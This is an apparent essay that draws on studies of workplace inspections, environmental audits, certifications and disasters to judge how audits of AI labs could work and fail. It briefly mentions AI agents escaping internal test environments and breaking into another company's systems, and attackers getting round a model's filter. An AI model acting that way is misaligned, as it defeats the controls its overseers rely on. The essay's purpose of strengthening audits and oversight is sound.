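In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off, $40,000 in most regions. In a typical case that year, a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, faced $73,275 in penalties. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cut-off to compare what happened near facilities with penalties just above and just below it. After a press release about one facility, others nearby improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft (Johnson, 2017) put the number at at least 40, and found 73% fewer violations at facilities in the same sector within five kilometres of the one named.

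The figure of 210 inspections per press release compares effects on compliance, not on injuries. Publicity also cannot replace inspections, because OSHA could publicise violations only after an inspector had found them.

The 2017 draft also suggests why publicity worked. Facilities improved where unions were strong, even if they had no union themselves, but not where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. An American Economic Association article warns that press releases may therefore work less well as unions and local newspapers decline.

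### How an inspection prevents an injury

The simplest explanation for why inspections reduce injuries is that employers fix the hazards they are cited for, such as a machine without a guard, to avoid another fine. If this were the only effect, inspections would prevent only the types of injury related to the citations. Mendeloff and Gray tested this with data on manufacturing plants from 1992 to 1998.

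Mendeloff and Gray found that much of the benefit came from fewer exertion injuries, such as those from lifting and repetitive movement, for which OSHA had no formal standards. At plants with fewer than 250 workers, inspections with penalties reduced these injuries by about 10% over four years. Injuries from getting caught in equipment, which OSHA's standards covered closely, did not fall significantly. Mendeloff and Gray infer that a bad inspection surprises managers and makes them focus more on safety in general. They caution that employers could have moved some injured workers to light duties instead of sending them home, which would have made time-off injuries appear to fall.

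When inspectors cited smaller plants for failing to provide protective equipment, eye abrasions fell by about a quarter over four years. A later study, *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010), again found that these citations prevented the most injuries.

Mendeloff and Gray found no significant overall effect from inspections with penalties at plants with 250 or more workers, although citations for missing protective equipment did reduce a few kinds of injury there. One possible reason is that large plants already have safety managers, so senior staff learn less from an inspection.

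Inspections can also shift a company's attention from one place to another. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which companies caught breaking the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states.

### Which of these mechanisms exist at an AI lab

Of the ways inspections can reduce workplace injuries, finding specific faults carries over best to AI labs. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6's safeguards, much as a factory fits a missing guard to a machine. But these fixes may be less durable than a machine guard, because attackers look for ways around them.

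Audits are less likely to make managers pay more attention to safety in general at a large lab. The big AI companies employ far more than 250 people and already have safety teams, so they resemble the plants where Mendeloff and Gray found no overall effect. If the comparison holds, an auditor who names a particular missing safeguard will do more good than one who gives a general verdict. Audits are also less often a surprise, because a lab that commissions its own review knows when the reviewers are coming.

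Audits of AI labs are mostly not backed by legal orders. A reviewer working for the company can only recommend changes. California can take a company to court under SB 53, and its lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction as well as penalties. But the state sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas OSHA typically issues citations a few weeks after a visit. SB 53's fines are small relative to a big lab's revenue, but the workplace evidence doesn't show that fines must be large to be useful. Modest fines accompanied real improvements, though in those cases an inspector had also visited the workplace and found the problem.

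Publicity about one AI lab may influence other labs more than publicity about one factory influences other factories, because there are few labs, they follow one another closely, and a serious incident makes international news. Their skilled staff could also press for changes, as strong unions did, though some may have a financial stake in a model's release. The larger obstacle is that a lab can often keep the details of an audit from outsiders, whereas OSHA's press releases listed each violation and its penalty.

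The most important difference is who writes the rules. An OSHA inspector enforces standards the government sets for every employer, and those standards must address real hazards at least some of the time, or enforcing them would not reduce injuries. Marlow writes its own framework, so an auditor may be enforcing a rule that has little to do with the danger. Tompa's review reports strong evidence that smoke-free workplace laws reduced exposure to second-hand smoke. Tompa suggested that they worked because they were clear, directly linked to the outcome and easy to check.

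There are also too few labs to repeat the factory studies. Suppose regulators sent auditors to a random half of the industry, and the audits cut incidents by 9%. If incidents happen independently, and the unaudited half has *N* of them, the expected gap is 0.09*N* and its standard error is about √(1.91*N*). For the gap to be twice its standard error:

0.09*N* = 2√(1.91*N*), so *N* ≈ 940

Researchers would typically need about 940 incidents among the unaudited companies to distinguish an effect of this size from chance. With a dozen or so companies and a handful of serious incidents each year, that would take far too long. Researchers could instead randomise within companies, for example by choosing at random which internal test environments get an unannounced check and comparing how often agents escape from each. Such a trial need not be expensive if the data are already being collected.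 The government already collected the injury data for the federal lottery study, which had a planned budget of about $153,000, according to AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. AI labs would first have to record incidents consistently, and lessons from one test environment could spread to the others and hide part of the effect.

A factory may run the same press for decades, so a guard fitted after one inspection can prevent injuries for years. AI models change much faster: Claude Mythos 5 took part in the hacking tests of July 2026, and Anthropic was already assessing Mythos 5.1 in September. A fix to one model may be obsolete before the next annual review. A change to the process, such as a rule that nobody at Marlow can start using a new model until an outside team has attacked its filter, lasts longer. OSHA lost some of the benefit of its inspections by relying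 on injury rates from two years earlier, and an AI auditor who concentrates on the model behind last year's incident would make the same mistake.

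## When paperwork and results part

A rule that outsiders must attack a new model's filter before anyone may use the model can outlast many individual fixes, but it is also easier to fake. Marlow could write the rule into its policy, train its staff on it and file a signed form for every model, while the hired attackers spend one afternoon on an out-of-date copy of the filter. That would be paper compliance, meeting a requirement in documents without changing the hazard it was written for. This can happen without anyone lying, because the managers who sign the forms may believe that the model is safer. An auditor who reads only the forms has no reason to disagree.

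### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Most organisations treat the two as one. Safety work includes training, risk assessments and audits. They argue that it is mostly a performance rather than goal-directed behaviour. It may help prevent injuries, but organisations often do it for other reasons too.

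Their model has four kinds of safety work, listed here with an example of each from Marlow:

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirming that the organisation values safety | The chief executive opens a staff meeting with a talk about catastrophic risk |
| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | Marlow publishes a summary of its compliance review |
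| Administrative | Setting and following rules | Staff complete a checklist before each release |
| Physical | Changing the working environment | Engineers make the model shut down if its filter fails |

The blog post *Smoke screen safety* rejects the scheme, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk and fits none of the four categories. The objection has some merit, since an engineer who halts a launch because a result looks odd may prevent more harm than any checklist. But the scheme is useful to someone reading an audit because it shows how much a company can do without reducing the hazard, as when three of the four categories are in perfect order but Marlow's filter does nothing.

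Safety professionals may spend most of their time on the work in those three rows. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), a close study of how they work, found that they concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social tasks. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. They also had difficulty getting physical changes made, because line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. An AI lab's safety team would have the same difficulty if it wrote the framework while other teams controlled the code and the release date.

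Paperwork still has some value. Without access records, nobody could work out who had copied a model's weights. Mendeloff and Gray found that inspections can even reduce injuries that no formal standard covers. Any kind of safety work can reduce injuries, but an auditor has to check that it did.

### What companies change after an audit

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) point out in *How audits fail according to accident investigations* that organisations rely heavily on safety audits, yet few researchers have studied how well they work. In *Audit masquerade*, the same three researchers studied safety audit reports and corrective actions, the changes a company makes to resolve an auditor's findings. Summarising the study in the safety magazine *Safeguard*, Bateman wrote that the audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that come before a disaster, and served more as a source of comfort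 than as a way to find and fix serious problems.

Corrective actions show what the audit changed. Suppose an auditor finds that Marlow's filter failed one night and that staff took nine hours to notice. Either of two responses would get the finding marked "closed" in the auditor's tracking sheet. Marlow could add a sentence to its policy, "staff shall respond promptly to filter failures", and email the new version to everyone. Or its engineers could make the model stop answering whenever the filter fails, then break the filter on purpose to test the shutdown.

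Anyone with the list of corrective actions can sort them by what they changed:

| What the action changed | Number in Marlow's audit |
|---|---|
| A document | 7 |
| Training or a reminder to staff | 2 |
| A safeguard, or the conditions in which the model runs | 1 |

Marlow could truthfully announce that it had resolved all ten findings, although only one of the fixes changed a safeguard. The share of fixes that change a safeguard is a rough guide, since one engineering change may matter more than nine edits, and sometimes the document really was the problem. Sorting only the findings that concern severe harm this way is more informative, because a company that answers those with new wording has probably left people as exposed as before.

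*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, by Rae and Alexander, defines probative blindness as a safety activity giving people assurance that the facts do not justify. Rae and Alexander see it both in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety work. A simple precaution is to write down, before an audit begins, which result would count as bad news. If Marlow's managers cannot think of one, the audit would reassure them whatever the state of the filter. That may be worse than having no audit, since people who feel reassured have less reason to keep looking for problems.

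### A factory certified weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate without sending its own staff to the building. A local contractor did the inspection. Under SA8000, the factory pays the certifier. Ali Enterprises had good reason to want a certificate because foreign buyers use them to choose suppliers. Its main customer was KiK, a German discount retailer.

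The building had barred windows and a wooden mezzanine that burned, and survivors described locked doors. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire in an extortion dispute, and RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. A factory full of cloth needs exits that work whatever starts a fire, so the arson does not explain why so many people could not get out.

The inspectors could have missed the locked doors without being dishonest, because a manager can unlock a door for a visit and lock it again afterwards. Bars and a wooden floor are much harder to hide. Nobody who signed off the factory appears to have tested whether hundreds of people could leave it quickly. An unannounced evacuation drill would have shown this within minutes, which fire-safety documents could not do.

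### A dam declared stable

The auditors at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, did examine the hazard that killed people. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron mine collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again that September.

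Dams of this type can fail through liquefaction, in which wet, loosely packed waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers express the margin against failure as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength of the dam ÷ load it must bear

A dam with a safety factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the conditions relevant to liquefaction, a margin of 9%. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, a margin of 30%. The engineers signed off anyway, on the grounds that the lower figure was acceptable. The data on the strength of the waste were uncertain, and an error of 10% would have erased the margin.

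Vale paid TÜV SÜD for the declaration and also gave it other consulting work. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that the dam would fall short and that Vale would press for a signature. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale in 2022 of obtaining fraudulent stability certificates, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

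The declaration also covered only the dam's stability. Vale's canteen and offices stood below the dam, in the path of the waste, and many of the dead were there. Moving those buildings would have saved lives even if the engineers were wrong about the dam, but the declaration gave nobody a reason to ask for the move.

At both sites, the organisation that needed the certificate was the auditor's customer. Other industries have found ways to weaken the incentive this gives auditors to approve, but AI auditors will recognise the pressure at Brumadinho, which was over the threshold for passing. When a test result is unfavourable, disputing the threshold is often easier than rebuilding the safeguard.

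To learn how often certificates mislead, researchers have to compare many organisations inside a certification scheme with similar ones outside it. Two disasters cannot show this, because people study certificates after disasters and rarely after uneventful years.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to join a new program called Responsible Care. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

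*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a program much like today's AI frameworks. Its codes covered companies' practices rather than their results, and each company set its own targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, but the code did not specify by how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify anything. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

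King and Lenox could test the program because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. Their data started before the program did, running from 1987 to 1996, and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger. They divided the pounds emitted by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year, and classed a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more. Finally, they measured how quickly members and non-members improved.

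Companies that polluted heavily for their type were more likely to be members of the program, as were companies in dirtier industries. In the simpler statistical models, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies mainly on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement, and there is only weak evidence that it slowed it.

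Other explanations remain possible. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data cover routine pollution, so they might not show a benefit in another area, such as fewer worker accidents.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member of Responsible Care that cut its emissions by 40% could plausibly have credited the program, but companies outside it were cutting theirs too. King and Lenox found that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to about their old pace. They suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, membership hid the difference between careful and careless members.

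Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with self-regulation programs. The first is adverse selection, in which poor performers join to benefit from the other members' reputation. The second is moral hazard, in which members reduce their efforts once membership protects them. The third is free riding, in which companies let others do the expensive work but share the benefit, since the public tends to judge an industry as a whole. All three could affect AI companies that publish frameworks nobody checks.

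The association did change the program. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the research that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, later called the program's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the program achieve its promise. In the same article, King observes that the more successful programs often have third parties check compliance.

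Outside verification removes an obvious weakness, but it is itself safety work. To show that it cut pollution, researchers would have to find that members' emissions began to fall faster than those of comparable non-members after verification started.

### A certificate that marked safer workplaces

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It seems unlikely to be linked to better results, because it too required procedures and set no maximum injury rate, so a workplace with a bad record could still qualify.

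*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) nevertheless found that certified American workplaces were safer, for two reasons. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, and after getting it they had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than similar workplaces without one. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

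The data came from certification bodies and from a government injury survey that employers must answer if selected. According to LRQA's *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast about an earlier draft, ten certification bodies supplied the names and dates for just over 1,300 certifications. Each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds that it would adopt the standard in the next two years, and each case involving lost time with 36% lower odds. LRQA sells certification, and its guest, Martin Cottam, chairs the committee responsible for the newer standard, so neither is neutral. Cottam did mention contrary evidence from two smaller Spanish studies, which found that companies seeking certification had worse injury rates than others.

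To separate the two reasons, the researchers matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had looked similar beforehand, then compared how the two groups changed. Invented figures show how this works:

| | Injuries a year before | Injuries a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace that gets the certificate | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Matched workplace that does not | 4.0 | 3.5 |

A typical workplace in the same industry might have started with 5.0 injuries, compared with 4.0 at the certified workplace. That difference is selection, because it existed before anyone was certified. Injuries then fell by 1.2 to 2.8 at the certified workplace, and by 0.5 to 3.5 at its uncertified match. The certificate may have caused the remaining difference of 0.7, which is 20% of 3.5. Comparing the certified workplace only with its own past would have given a fall of 30%.

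Matching can account only for differences that the researchers can see. If a new manager who cares about safety both applies for the certificate and replaces the old machines, the certificate's estimated effect will include the benefit of the new machines. The survey also depends on employers' own injury records, which can be incomplete.

A Danish study of the same standard, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), had a less favourable result. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification (95% confidence interval 2 to 24%) and was 15% lower three years after it (3 to 25%), so certification had added almost nothing to the gap. The researchers also found no reduction in reportable accidents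 overall.

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to seek certification, or workplaces may have improved while they were preparing for the audit. The second would mean that certification did prevent accidents, but that the improvement came before the certificate was issued. The two studies also counted different things, since the Danish one used accidents reported to a national insurance register.

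The disagreement matters little to a company choosing a supplier, because certified workplaces were safer on average in both countries. A regulator considering compulsory certification has only the American estimate to rely on, and even that comes from workplaces that volunteered.

Individual cases can also be far worse than the average. ISHN's *Factory certification schemes pose danger to safety health profession*, an opinion article, discusses two Chinese factories that held OHSAS 18001 certificates. A buyer who relied on the American average would have been wrong about both. When the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories, inspected them, it found an inactive health and safety committee that held no regular meetings, carried out no internal audits and did not involve workers.

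### Why this certificate did better

Cottam acknowledges that the American study does not show how the certificate changed daily work, so any explanation of the difference from Responsible Care is partly a guess. The most obvious difference is that outside auditors checked the certified companies, while Responsible Care in the 1990s relied only on the chief executive's signature. Certification audits include interviews with managers and workers as well as a review of documents, according to the US Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*. In those interviews, workers can tell the auditor if nobody follows a procedure.

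The way organisations joined probably explains much of the selection. A chemical company had to accept Responsible Care to belong to its trade association, and it might have wanted membership for the lobbying or the reputation. OHSAS 18001 certified only safety management, and individual sites could apply for it. A site that already trained its staff and kept its machines in order would spend less to get certified. Careful organisations are more likely to have a certificate when it costs them less than it costs careless ones.

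The standard was also well suited to preventing the injuries that the study measured. Ordinary workplace injuries are frequent, and a routine of reporting and fixing hazards can catch causes such as a wet floor or a missing guard. A dam's operators, by contrast, have no small collapses to learn from. The American study is therefore good evidence about cuts and falls but not about disasters like the one at Brumadinho, just as low injury rates gave BP little information about the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

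AI labs face both frequent and rare hazards. Account misuse and filter failures happen often enough that a well-run routine can reduce them, so a certificate that requires such a routine might do some good. A model helping someone cause a pandemic is closer to the rare kind. For that hazard, an auditor has to test the safeguard directly and hold it to a safety margin chosen in advance.

### Warning signs in an AI lab's audit

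A sign on this list sometimes has a good explanation, so one alone does not prove paper compliance. Several together would justify giving a passed audit very little weight.

- The company resolved most of the serious findings by editing a policy or retraining staff. A reader should look for the finding that led to a change in the model, the filter or the test environment, and for a repeat test afterwards.
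- Nobody tested a safeguard in use. The auditor read the design of the filter, but no one attacked the version that customers get, or set off an alarm at night to see who responded.
- The pass rate stays the same whatever the incidents. If a lab passes in the year its agents break into another company's systems, and the auditor's wording matches that of the quiet year before, the audit probably does not measure whatever went wrong.
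- The passing mark moved after the result came in, even if the new mark has a technical justification, as the dam's margin of 9% did.
- The people who signed the report did not see the evidence themselves. They relied on a contractor's checklist or on extracts that the company had chosen.
- The report counts safety work, such as hours of testing or staff trained, where it should give results.
- The scope stops just short of the worst hazard, for example by leaving out models that only staff can use.
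- The audit produced no bad news at all. A careful outsider who spends weeks inside a fast-moving company will nearly always find something that needs fixing, so an empty list of findings more likely reflects a shallow search than a faultless lab.

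## Audit designs that worked in other industries

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used to report few violations. In one sample of factories, they reported that 93% met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Four economists ran a randomised experiment to test whether changing how auditors were hired and paid would make them report honestly, and whether honest reporting would reduce pollution.

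### Taking the choice of auditor away from the factory

A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to commission an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards: auditors needed science or engineering degrees, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for a false report.

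These rules did not prevent dishonest reports. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, although three visits and proper laboratory tests cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Auditors who charged so little were probably inventing some of the readings. Duflo and colleagues reported to the study's funder that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

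The false readings clustered just under the legal limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the independent engineers' readings. A reading in that range passes without looking suspiciously low. Anyone with a large set of audit results and a known pass mark can check for the same clustering.

Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions and divided them at random. The old system continued at 240 plants. At the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

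- They picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor about $900 from a central pool, whatever the findings.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700.

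Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

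Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). On one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged wastewater without further treatment, so a fall of that size would be about 43. That would take an average plant from 191 to 148, still far above the legal limit of 30. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

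The pollution result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction in pollution, and they had the most to fear from an accurate report. Gujarat's regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over a limit, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. Many plants already owned treatment equipment, and Duflo and colleagues heard that owners left it unused because polluting cost them so little. The new audits gave those owners a reason to use it. Without a regulator willing to punish the worst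 plants, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Testing every combination would have required 2⁴ = 16 groups with about 30 plants in each, too few for a clear answer. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. For example, plants that still chose their own auditors could pick lenient ones even if a central pool paid them. Auditors could also take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody repeated their readings.

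When the bonuses began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The Gujarat results do not prove that a central pool works without bonuses.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They followed the reform for only two years and warn that the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually start colluding with them.

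### Inspecting more often, or in better places

The same economists also tested a simpler remedy, doubling government inspections at a random group of Gujarat's plants from about two a year to four (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). An earlier draft by Duflo and colleagues reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to get a citation. Yet they complied only slightly more with pollution limits, and the extra visits made the regulator no more likely to find plants polluting at five times the limit.

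Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did little because they went to plants at random, even though inspectors already had a fair idea which plants polluted most. If one plant in 20 is an extreme polluter, only about five in 100 random visits will reach one. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model built on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

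That explanation is plausible but not proven. In their earlier report, the researchers also noted that several steps separate an inspection from a penalty, which would weaken the effect of any inspection. American safety inspectors did reduce injuries at randomly chosen sites, but they chose them from lists of dangerous workplaces.

The findings of the two Gujarat experiments are compatible because they involved different kinds of choices. The first took choices away from auditors, who had been deciding what to report about clients who paid them. The second found that inspectors, who had no client to please, did better when they could choose which plants to visit. It therefore makes sense to fix in advance what an auditor measures, how, and what counts as a pass, but to let the auditor decide where to look. At Marlow, every auditor would run the same attack test on the filter but could choose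 which internal systems to search for unfiltered copies of the model.

Evidence from American nursing homes also favours precise standards. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) followed homes after inspectors cited them for any of 14 kinds of poor care. Some citations led to lasting improvements, but those with vaguer criteria and lower fines had little effect. The study cannot show whether the vagueness or the low fines caused the difference.

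Letting inspectors choose every plant they visit would also be a mistake. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its inspectors must have been missing some heavy polluters. Making some visits random would give inspectors a chance of finding problems that nobody suspects.

### A binding agreement in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Auditors had visited factories in the building under voluntary codes of conduct, but they checked working conditions and did not assess whether the building could carry its load.

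The Hague Institute for Global Justice's *Enforcement of Fundamental Labor Rights* (2014) suggested that governments explore an international factory inspectorate. Clothing brands and two global union federations had already signed a contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

Before the Accord, a brand could commission an audit, keep the result private and go on buying from a factory that failed. The Accord prevented this. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and the Accord published their findings and each factory's progress on repairs. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016, and one brand later settled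 for $2.3 million. Workers also gained the right to refuse to enter a building they believed was unsafe, a right that could have saved lives at Rana Plaza.

By 2018, factories covered by the Accord had fixed more than 80% of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections. Repairs are a much more direct measure of danger than audit visits. But factories were not randomly assigned to the Accord, and the government and other buyers were demanding repairs at the same time, so it is hard to say how many deaths the Accord itself prevented. The engineers also had not been inspecting boilers when one exploded at a covered factory in July 2017 and killed 13 people.

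Experimental evidence supports a narrower reform. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have health and safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories had ignored the rule. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports an experiment with 29 foreign clothing companies that had committed to enforce the rule on their suppliers. The companies belonged to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate program from the Accord. According to Boudreau's summary, the experiment covered 84 factories over nearly a year, and the companies enforced the rule at a random selection of them.

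Enforcement made factories comply better with the law. It also produced a small but statistically significant improvement in safety indicators, as Boudreau explains on the development site VoxDev. The trial had only 84 factories and less than a year of data, so it could not have shown whether the committees prevented rare disasters such as fires or collapses.

Boudreau found that well-managed factories improved most, while badly managed ones did not improve at all and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Outside pressure seems to have worked where managers could already turn a new rule into routine practice, so it did not help the factories that most needed it. Boudreau found no sign that the committees reduced wages, employment or productivity.

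### Who does the audit, and at what time of day

Different auditors record different violations even when they apply the same rules. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams recorded fewer violations if they had less experience or training, if all their members were men, if they had visited the supplier before, or if the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

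The finding about payment fits the evidence from Gujarat. But nobody repeated these audits independently, so a short list of violations could mean either a lenient audit team or a better factory. The result for repeat visits is especially ambiguous, because a supplier may have fixed the problems found on the first visit.

Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. It found no sign that the returning inspectors had become corrupt. Restaurants had learned what each inspector cared about and concentrated on that, and inspectors paid closer attention on their first visit.

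This is a good argument for changing auditors regularly, but rotation alone is weak protection. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in place when 29% of readings were false, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. Rotation also discards what auditors have learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing.

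An inspector's schedule matters as well. In a working paper on thousands of food-safety inspections, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) found that inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day. If that effect compounds, the fifth restaurant of the day gets about 12% fewer citations than it would have got as the first:

1 − (1 − 0.0315)⁴ ≈ 12%

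Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit might keep them at work past their usual finishing time. Each extra violation they found at one restaurant raised the number they cited at the next by 1.51%, so a clean kitchen could look worse because the inspector had just left a dirty one. Ibanez and Toffel tested whether citations fell during the day because inspectors left cleaner restaurants for later, and found that this did not explain the decline.

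The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) estimates that correcting these biases would lead inspectors to find about 11% more violations. A manager can make part of the correction at almost no cost by scheduling the riskiest site first in the day and leaving enough time for the last one. But the study measured citations and did not test whether a better schedule would prevent food poisoning.

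### When the inspectors leave

The Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals in the United States, visits them unannounced. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1.7 million older and disabled patients at 1,984 hospitals, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Of those admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks, a difference of about two deaths per 1,000 patients.

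The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After Barnett and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the difference in mortality was 0.38 percentage points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74). The number of admissions and the length of stay did not change significantly, so hospitals do not appear to have lowered mortality by turning patients away. The researchers do not know what staff did differently. Jena suggested, in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, that people may have concentrated harder.

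If so, at least some of the benefit disappeared when the inspectors left. Chen and Dillender observed this in nursing homes, which report daily staff hours. On the peak day of an inspection, the average home added 10.2 nurse hours and 6.6 nurse assistant hours. It also admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, often to hospitals. By the day after the inspection, staffing had returned to its usual level or slightly below.

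An inspector who visited only during that week would overestimate the home's usual quality. The ratings were still useful for comparing homes. Chen and Dillender estimate that a stay in a home with an above-average rating reduced a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%, compared with a lower-rated home. They used people's tendency to choose a home near where they live to separate the effect of the home from the health of its patients. An audit can therefore overstate every organisation's safety and still rank them roughly correctly, particularly if they all prepare for it to a similar extent.

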